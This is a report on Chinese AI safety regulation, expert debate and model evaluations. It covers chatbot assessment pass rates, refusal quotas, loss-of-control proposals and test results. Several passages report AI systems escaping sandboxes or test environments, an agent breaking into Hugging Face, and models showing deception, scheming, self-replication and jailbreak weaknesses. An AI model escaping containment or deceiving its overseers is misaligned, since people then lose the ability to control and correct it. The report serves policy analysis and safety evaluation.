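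A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The main guide to the assessment is a set of requirements that TC260 published in February 2024, the same document whose title translators render with either "safety" or "security". It became a recommended national standard in 2025. Its recommended status makes little practical difference to chatbot companies, because the regulator expects the assessment as part of the compulsory filing.

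### Releasing a chatbot, step by step

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The numbers below come from the 2024 requirements.

1. The company checks its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. It then has people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 98 per cent must be acceptable, so 80 bad items in 4,000 is the limit. Software must check a further sample of at least a tenth of the data to the same standard.

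2. It builds a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions must cover all 31 risks in the requirements. Each of the 17 risks concerning core socialist values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14, which include trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine, needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company decides how to distribute the rest.

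3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model and has people judge the answers. At least 90 per cent must be acceptable. Automated checks have to reach the same rate.

4. It tests refusals with two further banks of at least 500 questions each. In a sample of 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95 per cent, or 285. In a sample of 300 that it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent, or 15.

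5. It sends its assessment, keyword list, test questions and other papers to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there review them and question the model themselves before the case goes to the national office. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list.

6. After launch the company labels its output, handles complaints and continues to watch for illegal content.

A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model must use a model that the CAC has already approved, but the company's own registration is simpler.

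The limit on refusals in step 4 prevents developers from passing by having their models refuse everything political. The regulator wants chatbots to discuss the country's history and system in an acceptable way, which takes more work than blocking a list of words.

The 90 per cent rate in step 3 suits this purpose but would be a poor test for rare, severe harms. A few objectionable answers about commercial ethics may be tolerable, but even one correct set of instructions for making a pathogen would not be. Because the rate applies to the whole sample, a model could fail every question about one risk and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concern that risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and the requirements allow 100 bad answers.

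Under the general provisions, providers should pay attention to long-term risks and be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The provisions also mention malicious software and biological and chemical weapons. But there is no question bank or pass rate for any of these dangers, so a company can complete every numbered test without finding out whether its model is capable of them.

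### Labels, companions and fines

The CAC and three other bodies issued labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September. Providers must put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video that people could mistake for the real thing. They must also put a hidden mark in the file's data, which platforms check when a user uploads it. The rules help against both fraud and political rumours.

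The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or other companions. The CAC issued a draft in December 2025 and the final measures in April 2026. In the draft, it asked providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a person take over when a user talks of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. The final measures took effect on 15 July. That month, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the largest companies were withdrawing features before the measures took effect.

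Emotional dependence does not fit well into the categories of content, data, misuse or loss of control. These measures show that Chinese regulators will act on a harm that has little to do with politics or state security, though they still use familiar methods. They impose duties on services offered to the public and require an assessment once a service grows large.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. The September draft dealt mainly with penalties and raised the maximum fine for companies to 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*, a digest for lawyers. The adopted law also has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, data resources and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment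 and oversight. Regulators can cite the article when they draft new rules, but it places no requirements on developers.

The 2023 ethics review measures come closer to regulating research itself. Outside experts must conduct a second review of a short list of sensitive projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. This category might cover some uses of advanced agents. The reviewers judge whether a project is ethically acceptable, but the measures do not require them to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

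| Binding rule | Content risk | Data and cyber risk | Misuse risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, with the testing requirements | Yes, with pass rates | Yes | Mentioned, no test | Mentioned, no test |
| Labelling measures | Yes | No | Deception with fakes | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Yes | Yes, with fines | Cyberattacks | General promise of oversight |
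| Human-like interaction measures | Yes | Personal data | No | No |
| Ethics review measures | Systems that sway opinion | In part | Not specifically | Review of some autonomous systems |

None of these rules requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or a tendency to escape control. China also has no general AI law that might require such tests. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise of legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The two 2024 drafts by scholars remain proposals.

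### What happens in an emergency

Xi's repeated request for early warning and emergency response has a long administrative history. Chinese law divides the management of emergencies such as floods and epidemics into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials use four colours to show the level of warning, and each ministry and province keeps emergency plans. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security incidents along with emergencies such as epidemics and cyberattacks, but leaves the details to specialised plans. The specialised plan for cybersecurity incidents dates from 2017, well before AI chatbots became available to the public.

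In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), James Zhang and colleagues observe that China is extending the four phases to advanced AI but has not yet worked out the first two, prevention and warning. They propose borrowing from frontier safety policies, in which some AI developers state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will adopt if a model has them. Tests before release would belong to prevention. A result above an agreed threshold would serve as a warning and trigger measures the company had planned in advance, such as tighter protection of the model or a delayed release.

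The proposal would be practical for China because officials already know how to respond to graded warnings. They would not have to create a new kind of regulator or accept a foreign theory about superhuman machines. A ministry could use the scheme just as easily whether it sees AI as another industrial hazard or fears that it could cause human extinction.

The comparison with natural disasters fails because the state would not take the measurements itself. It has its own gauges for rivers and its own laboratories for disease, but for a model still in development it would depend on the developer, which may lose months and considerable money if it reports a bad result. The proposal would therefore need a legal duty to test and report, and probably some outside checking of the kind Li described.

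Existing reporting duties begin only after something has gone wrong. According to Mondaq, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour since 1 November 2025, and most other network operators within four. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and disabled part of a power grid, the grid operator would have to report it almost at once, and the AI company probably would too. If engineers caught the agent before it did any damage, the event might not count as a cybersecurity incident, even though regulators could learn more from it than from many ordinary hacks.

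### From voluntary guidance to binding rules

Optimists can point out that voluntary guidance in China has often become compulsory. The testing requirements began as a technical document and became, in practice, a condition for launching a chatbot, and labelling took a similar route. Optimists can therefore argue that China could still have a binding test for loss of control by 2028, even though it has none in 2026.

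Binding rules for AI agents may come next. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planners and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, Outlook India reported. They want developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it. They also want users to know which decisions an agent makes on its own and to keep the final say. The title listed by zh-ai-community is "Implementation Opinions", a type of document that guides officials and industry and does not normally carry penalties for companies, although Outlook India calls the requirements "rules". However, the same news report says China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first of its kind in the world.

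The sceptical reading is based on which parts of the framework became compulsory. Labelling became compulsory quickly because it served a purpose the CAC already had, and the CAC could enforce it through platforms it already supervised. The 2024 framework also warned about weapons and about AI seizing control, but two years later neither warning had led to a binding test. If regulators choose the parts of the framework that help them control information, time alone will not bring rules on loss of control. Alex Colville's conclusion that political control comes first is correct for the tests with pass rates, but it fits the companion rules less well and version 3.0 hardly at all.

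The sceptics describe the current law more accurately, but the optimists have a reasonable case about agents, where the regulator's old and new worries overlap. An agent that breaks into outside systems is a cybersecurity problem, so the CAC can forbid it without a new theory of AI risk. A mandatory standard could still be modest. It might require identities, permission limits and activity logs for agents on sale to the public, which are all useful, but leave out the experiments that companies run on unreleased models. A standard that required developers to test whether an agent can get out of its sandbox, and to hold it back if it can, would be China's first binding rule specifically on loss of control.

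## What Chinese researchers and state-linked institutes argue

Some of China's most senior computer scientists say in public that AI could wipe out humanity. Other experts who advise the state accept that people might lose control of AI but think the danger is far off, and a few worry more that safety rules will hold the industry back. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese researchers know the science fiction and the predictions of doom, and that many follow the same arguments on X as their Western colleagues. It therefore calls it "quite silly" to assume that China has no such debate, as foreigners who don't read Chinese sometimes do.

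None of these people can impose rules on companies, but some of them sit on the committees that draft principles and standards. Their disagreements therefore give some idea of which dangers on TC260's long list officials might eventually require companies to address.

### The case for fearing superintelligence

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI, worked for years at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is now at Renmin University. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which evaluates models. In a 2024 interview quoted in MIRI's memo, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, "will see humans as humans see ants". In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades.

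Zeng's remark to the UN Security Council is the stronger argument, because he claimed only that nobody has found grounds to expect a much more intelligent system to care about people. The comparison with ants assumes that such a system would be indifferent to them, which nobody can know. Zeng made a similar point in Washington in late April 2026, at a discussion organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, where he said that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. On this view, the people who want to build superintelligence have to show that they can control it.

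In 2023 Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a one-sentence statement that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2026 he explained to Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, why safety should come first. China Daily published English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's. The interview suggests that the Party considers the subject acceptable, since Peng works for its main newspaper, but not that the Party agrees with Zeng.

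Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

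By July 2026 Yao was using more technical language. At an evening meeting in Shanghai, he named three kinds of frontier risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a report by the host, the Institute for AI International Governance. "Long-horizon" probably refers to tasks that an agent carries out in many steps, although it could mean a distant danger. If he meant long tasks, researchers can test for the problem now, which they can't do for a new species.

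In a July 2026 report, Yang Qingfeng's group at Fudan University treats superintelligence as a risk to human existence but proposes that people and machines enter into ethical contracts instead of treating each other as opponents. A monitoring system would look for friction between the parties, suspend any conflict and leave the decision to people. The proposal fits poorly with the official phrase "always under human control", since a contract needs two parties that can keep or break it. It also doesn't answer Zeng's question about why a much stronger party would keep its side of the contract.

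### Why governance scholars stress cooperation

Xue Lan is a policy scholar who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. He shares much of Zeng's and Yao's concern. He, Yao and many Western scientists co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. But most of his own work is about what governments should do together.

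In 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good. Economists use the term for something, such as the eradication of a disease, that benefits every country, even those that did not help pay for it. Governments are tempted to leave the cost to others, so they do too little unless they coordinate. Xue told the audience at Sanders's event that existing agreements "are fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* notes that Washington was then debating whether it could separate safety talks with China from the contest for technological leadership.

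Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), complained in a 2026 CISS essay, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The development, application and governance of AI in China and the United States"), that discussion of Trump's visit to Beijing was mostly about tariffs, trade and chips. That September she wrote in *Foreign Policy* that official talks could not end the two countries' strategic rivalry but could help them manage shared risks and keep competition from causing a crisis. CISS published the Chinese version as Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"). As evidence that a consensus on safety was forming in China too, she cited recent public remarks by Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Zhipu AI. Both men's companies are trying to build more general AI, so their remarks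 are better evidence of what they expect to achieve than of what they would give up.

Other Chinese scholars argue for cooperation on biological risks. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Xi of Jilin University argues that models with their safeguards removed make it easier for terrorists to obtain or rebuild dangerous organisms. She points out that countries have no binding treaty on the subject and no way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Like most Chinese writers on governance, she wants the United Nations at its centre. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific associations jointly called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global framework (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*).

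A UN-centred system suits China's wish to win over developing countries, but it may be a poor way to prevent loss of control over AI. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said at a Chinese event in Paris in February 2025 that extreme risks depend mainly on the few countries with the most advanced technology. If he is right, an agreement between China and the United States would do more for safety than a declaration signed by 190 governments.

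Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University advise against basing such an agreement on nuclear arms control, the obvious model. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025), they argue that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons overlook how differently the two technologies work and cause harm. They say the comparison also implies that only two powers matter, as in the Cold War. Su and Jia do not dismiss the danger of AI and want cooperation on safety, but they think negotiators who start from this comparison will design the wrong institutions.

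### Development first

Some experts who support safety work insist that it should serve growth. Shen Weixing, who directs Tsinghua's institute of AI and law, told the same Paris audience that a focus on security should create good conditions for innovation and must not become an excuse to sacrifice development. He was describing how lawmakers think when they draft AI laws. His view is close to Xi's pairing of development and security, but it doesn't address what to do about dangers that only a delay can reduce.

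In a February 2025 article in the *South China Morning Post*, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads CISS, defended the open-source models for which Chinese companies are known. She was responding to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner who warns that publishing ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models are easier to misuse, but argued that faults are found sooner because anyone can inspect them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) discusses the article at length.

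Readers who suspect that Western warnings serve Western companies can point to this dispute, because limits on open release would hurt Chinese developers more than American companies that sell access to closed models. But a retired Chinese diplomat also has reason to defend Chinese exports. Suspicion about motives doesn't settle the technical question, and TC260 has since moved some way towards Bengio's position by warning that nobody can repair every copy of an open model.

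### Is loss of control urgent?

In a 58-page report released on 24 November 2025, CAICT researchers classed loss of control and self-awareness in future general AI as "medium-low priority", according to AI Safety in China. They judged each risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

CAICT's researchers give the highest priority to severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems, though they give no examples. They rate data leaks by chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority, since the leaks are likely and the technology is mature but the harm is fairly small. Loss of control would be extremely severe, but they consider it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. They still recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

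CAICT's method is a reasonable way for an overworked regulator to plan the coming year, but a poor way to prepare for a disaster. Suppose a data leak is certain and would cause one unit of harm, while loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance of happening and would cause a million units. The expected harm from loss of control is then 100 units, a hundred times that of the leak, yet CAICT's method ranks the leak first. Two of its three criteria favour familiar dangers. Safeguards against a new danger may take years to develop, so officials who wait until it is likely may start too late.

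CAICT works under the industry ministry, which wants companies to adopt AI quickly, so a low ranking for loss of control is convenient for the ministry. The ministry need not have dictated it, since many researchers in other countries also consider loss of control remote. The researchers left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, which is odd because CAICT's own president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about it.

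The November report may be an earlier version of CAICT (2026), *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"), which has 2025 in its title and January 2026 on its cover. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, discusses a CAICT report with the same title but doesn't mention the ranking. He says its four authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, and notes that they include "value alignment lapses" among unknown risks.

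The preface to the January document explains how AI safety differs from older work on network and data security. It says that AI risks take more varied forms, that defences are still experimental, that testing is harder and that existing management systems don't fit. This matters more than the ranking for the question of whether China treats AI safety as a separate concern, because experts at a state institute are arguing that officials cannot simply extend their cybersecurity rules to AI. The document also offers companies a framework for action and justifies it on economic grounds, saying that growth will last only if safety is built into it.

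### A different answer from the World Internet Conference

A year after CAICT's ranking, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report with a different emphasis, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The CAC organises the conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance. Contributors include staff of CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax, though some may only have commented on a draft. The writing group says the text does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

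The group sorts the risks of frontier AI by their effects and assesses the evidence for each. Military uses are outside its scope.

| Kind of risk | Evidence so far | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, with strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm already |
| False information | Synthetic content keeps spreading and is hard to detect | Substantial harm, with growing reach |
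| Failures in critical systems | More high-risk uses, more misjudgement and overreliance | Growing, could be significant |
| Effects on work, education and thinking | Still emerging | Limited now, builds up over time |
| Catastrophe and extinction | Mostly tests and expert judgement | Some harm emerging, could be severe |

Zeng's group agrees with CAICT that the evidence for catastrophic risk is thinner than for fraud or deepfakes, but they disagree about what officials should do. Zeng's group judges urgency partly by how much time people would have to intervene, and considers separately whether they could reverse the harm. Where time is short and the harm could be widespread and irreversible, the group wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut the system down. It says humanity lacks "rigorous scientific guarantees"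 that superintelligence would remain controllable, and wants researchers to proceed cautiously with work that could lead to superintelligence until they have shown that it is safe.

The paper also cites evidence that was not available to CAICT in November 2025. In incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, models left the intended limits of their test environments and affected real systems. By CAICT's own criteria, these incidents should raise the priority of loss of control, because they make it more likely and the technology behind it more mature.

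But the writing group calls for caution rather than a ban, and it does not specify who would decide when a system is safe enough. With so many corporate contributors, the document was unlikely to go further. The group also assessed how well 24 countries were prepared, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Without such reports, a government would struggle to notice that a remote risk had become urgent.

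CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" (失控) in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes a system that fails to follow its rules or people's wishes from a situation in which people can no longer operate or manage it. A faulty delivery robot that someone can still switch off fits only the first description. Zeng is worried about the second, but an official who uses the term could mean either.

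### Who should be able to stop a dangerous system

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two groups of scholars that wrote draft AI laws, argued in a long 2025 essay that China needs a comprehensive AI law soon. He says existing rules are fragmented and weakly enforced, and AI is too dangerous to develop first and regulate later. Citing scientists' warnings about superintelligence, he proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

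Zhou's proposal would cover models in development, which the 2023 generative AI measures do not. It would also give an already powerful government another power over private companies, and the strict conditions would mean little unless someone outside the State Council could enforce them. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive law.

In the 2025 edition of the World Internet Conference report, Zeng's group suggested international emergency protocols that would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Governments would also need to decide what triggers a suspension. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, has proposed levels of response instead of fixed red lines. Officials could then react to a warning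 sign before a developer crosses a line, but the developer could argue indefinitely about which level applies.

Weng Chunlu was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials, when he wrote about how to prepare for an AI "Chernobyl accident". His 2025 article, *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"), argues that other writers treat AI as an ordinary social risk, and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backup systems. The reactor comparison avoids some of the problems that Su and Jia find in comparisons with nuclear weapons, because operators can cause a reactor accident themselves, without an enemy. Weng had little influence as a student, but his article shows that someone at the Party's own school can write about an AI catastrophe without treating the idea as foreign.

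### What CnAISDA is

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as its AI safety institute. The association was launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit. The hosts' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), is dated the next day, and in July 2026 the institute again gave February 2025 as the official launch date. Accounts that give June 2025 may have taken the date from the study by Singer and colleagues, which appeared on 16 June.

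CnAISDA grew out of competition among Chinese groups. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several groups seem to have wanted to become China's counterpart, and rival bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations bearing almost the same name that CnAISDA later adopted. The government could avoid choosing a winner by backing a network, though DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that neither Zeng's Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai counterpart was listed as a member.

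That list has eight institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID's inclusion is surprising because it had done little on AI and mostly supports industry associations. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development.

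The association announced no director before the launch, and its website named ten experts without giving their roles. AI Frontiers later listed Fu Ying, Yao, Xue and Zeng among the leaders, along with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. In practice the association is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number and where several of its best-known members are based.

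CnAISDA's main job is to represent China to foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and saw few signs that it would take on work inside China. It has no power over developers, and in 2025 it had no separate budget or staff. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. In July 2026 CnAISDA brought together more than 70 people in Shanghai to discuss testing and standards, but the research presented there came from its members.

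It is less clear how close CnAISDA is to the government. Fu says that China established it "with government support", and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed the backing. CAICT and CCID both belong to the industry ministry, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry, if any, was responsible for CnAISDA. They thought the commission was a possible patron. With no ministry clearly in charge, nobody has to answer for CnAISDA's results, but its members can talk to foreign experts more freely than a ministry could.

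The document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris differs slightly between English and Chinese. The English version calls for governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) of such systems and does not mention thresholds. This matters because setting a threshold means deciding in advance which test result is too dangerous, which a general promise of warning does not require. Both versions mention existential risk, unlike leaders' speeches and the Five-Year Plan.

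CnAISDA therefore only partly gives China an institution whose job is AI safety. It includes people who sincerely worry about catastrophe, but the organisation's work is diplomacy. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

### What surveys can show

The best-documented survey covers students, not AI researchers. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed or strongly agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. According to Corvino and Li's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, 60.7 per cent said that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and about 26 per cent expected safe development either way.

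The students were optimistic about AI in general but still took existential risk fairly seriously. They ranked it third among their concerns, behind the use of AI for surveillance and misinformation, and ahead of inequality, political tension and bias.

The students ranked surveillance first even though the Chinese state uses AI surveillance heavily. Students who were simply repeating safe opinions would probably have chosen something else. Some may have been thinking of companies or foreign governments, but the result still suggests that constraints on speech did not determine every answer. The sample is much less useful for judging public opinion, because the students attend China's two most selective universities, many can expect to gain from AI, and they answered before anyone had used a Chinese reasoning model or agent.

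Polls of the general public show even more optimism. More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with under 45 per cent of Americans, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The essay argues that fear can look like enthusiasm in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A clerk who believes that only people who master AI will keep their jobs has good reason to tell a pollster they welcome it.

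Censorship can affect poll results even when people answer honestly, because it limits the bad news they see about a technology. A press report quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) describes how censors removed online posts about self-driving car crashes, and how state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. But the same report mentions a feminist group that publicly complained about tutorials for making sexual deepfakes, so criticism of some harms gets through.

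Polls from different countries are also hard to compare because respondents face different risks when they give an unwelcome answer. In a discussion of the student survey on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explained that they had translated many questions from Western surveys so that they could compare results directly. This helps make the wording comparable, but it doesn't remove the difference in risk. The polls can show that enthusiasm for AI is widespread in China, but that doesn't establish that the public would oppose stricter safety rules. The students' answers on cooperation suggest that many educated people might support them.

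### Do the experts influence policy?

The best evidence of influence is Xi's phrase about human control, since an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan used similar wording in 2021. No public record traces the phrase from the committee to Xi, and others could have come up with it independently. But Xue advises the State Council, and the wording is close enough that borrowing seems more likely than coincidence.

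Singer and colleagues saw Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 as another sign, and thought the people behind CnAISDA might be shaping the leadership's views. The timing is consistent with this, but the early warning and emergency response Xi asked for were already routine in disaster management, so his officials could have proposed them without advice from a Tsinghua professor.

CAICT's role is unclear. Two months after its researchers gave loss of control a medium-low priority, its president, Yu, briefed the Politburo meeting at which Xi raised the subject. Yu may have been more worried than his researchers, or Xi's speechwriters may have taken the idea from someone else. The low ranking may have affected CAICT's daily work more than it affected Xi's speech. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, but Ding noticed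 that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination.

Zeng's position at the World Internet Conference gives him direct access to the CAC. AI Safety in China said the 2025 report could affect the regulator's views, but found that official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out its safety. Ten months later, the CAC's standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its framework, which includes warnings about deceptive models. The experts may have helped persuade the drafters, but a series of alarming incidents would probably have influenced them anyway.

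Experts have had much less success when they ask for institutions or legal powers. Many observers took the Third Plenum's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system to hint that China would create an institute to test frontier models. Seven months later, CnAISDA appeared instead. Zhou's safety valve would need a general AI law, which China still lacks. A testing body with its own budget and the right to examine unreleased models would be much better evidence of the experts' influence than another of their phrases appearing in a speech.

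## What Chinese evaluators and companies do

Chinese evaluators already test models for several of the dangers on TC260's list, including cyberattack, deception and help with weapons. The best-documented tests come from Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. No Chinese rule makes a model's release depend on these tests, and the companies that build the models publish few results of their own. Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that most of the testing time at these companies goes to the political and social content that regulators check before launch.

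### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It covers models from 15 leading Chinese and American developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia AI uses some benchmarks to measure what a model can do and others to measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. It also calculates a Risk Index, in which the most worrying models are those with strong abilities and weak safeguards.

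Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025) reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over the previous year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattack and 17 per cent for chemistry. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The models' safeguards were much weaker than their capabilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of the models refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent.

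Results varied among American companies and among Chinese ones. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a consistently low risk index for all four dangers, but the loss-of-control risk of Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply. The risk indexes of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose early in cyberattack, biology and chemistry and then fell back, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Concordia AI also tried 31 methods of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and only the GPT and Claude families scored above 80 throughout. These figures support the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models better than other companies do, but not that American companies in general do so.

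Concordia AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about as safe as closed ones except in biology. This probably overstates how safe the open models are, because they were tested before any user had removed their safeguards.

The loss-of-control figures need the most caution, because they rely partly on a benchmark of honesty. Only four models scored above 80 on it, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or plans. But a model that lies readily may still be unable to escape human control.

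Later editions were more alarming. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and in August its newsletter AI Safety in China announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That is a much larger rise than in the first report, although changes to the scoring method in the new version may account for some of it. Concordia AI set the threshold itself, so developers have no legal duty to act when their models cross it.

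### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for what developers should do in that situation. It sets two limits for each kind of risk, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable danger. Developers may deploy a model below the yellow line as usual if they keep monitoring it. If a model falls between the lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend its development, deployment or both.

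The laboratory then tested recent frontier models against these lines and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or for AI research without human control. Most stayed below it for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but some reasoning models did not. Most crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. The framework would ask developers to take extra precautions with models in that zone, so staying below the red lines did not amount to a general clearance.

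Cyberattack results in particular go out of date quickly. In late 2025 the laboratory and two partners tested seven frontier models with PACEbench, a set of simulated networks with several machines and real defences. The models managed some simple single-flaw tasks, did much worse on larger networks, and never got past a working web firewall, AI Safety in China reported. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By the following July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

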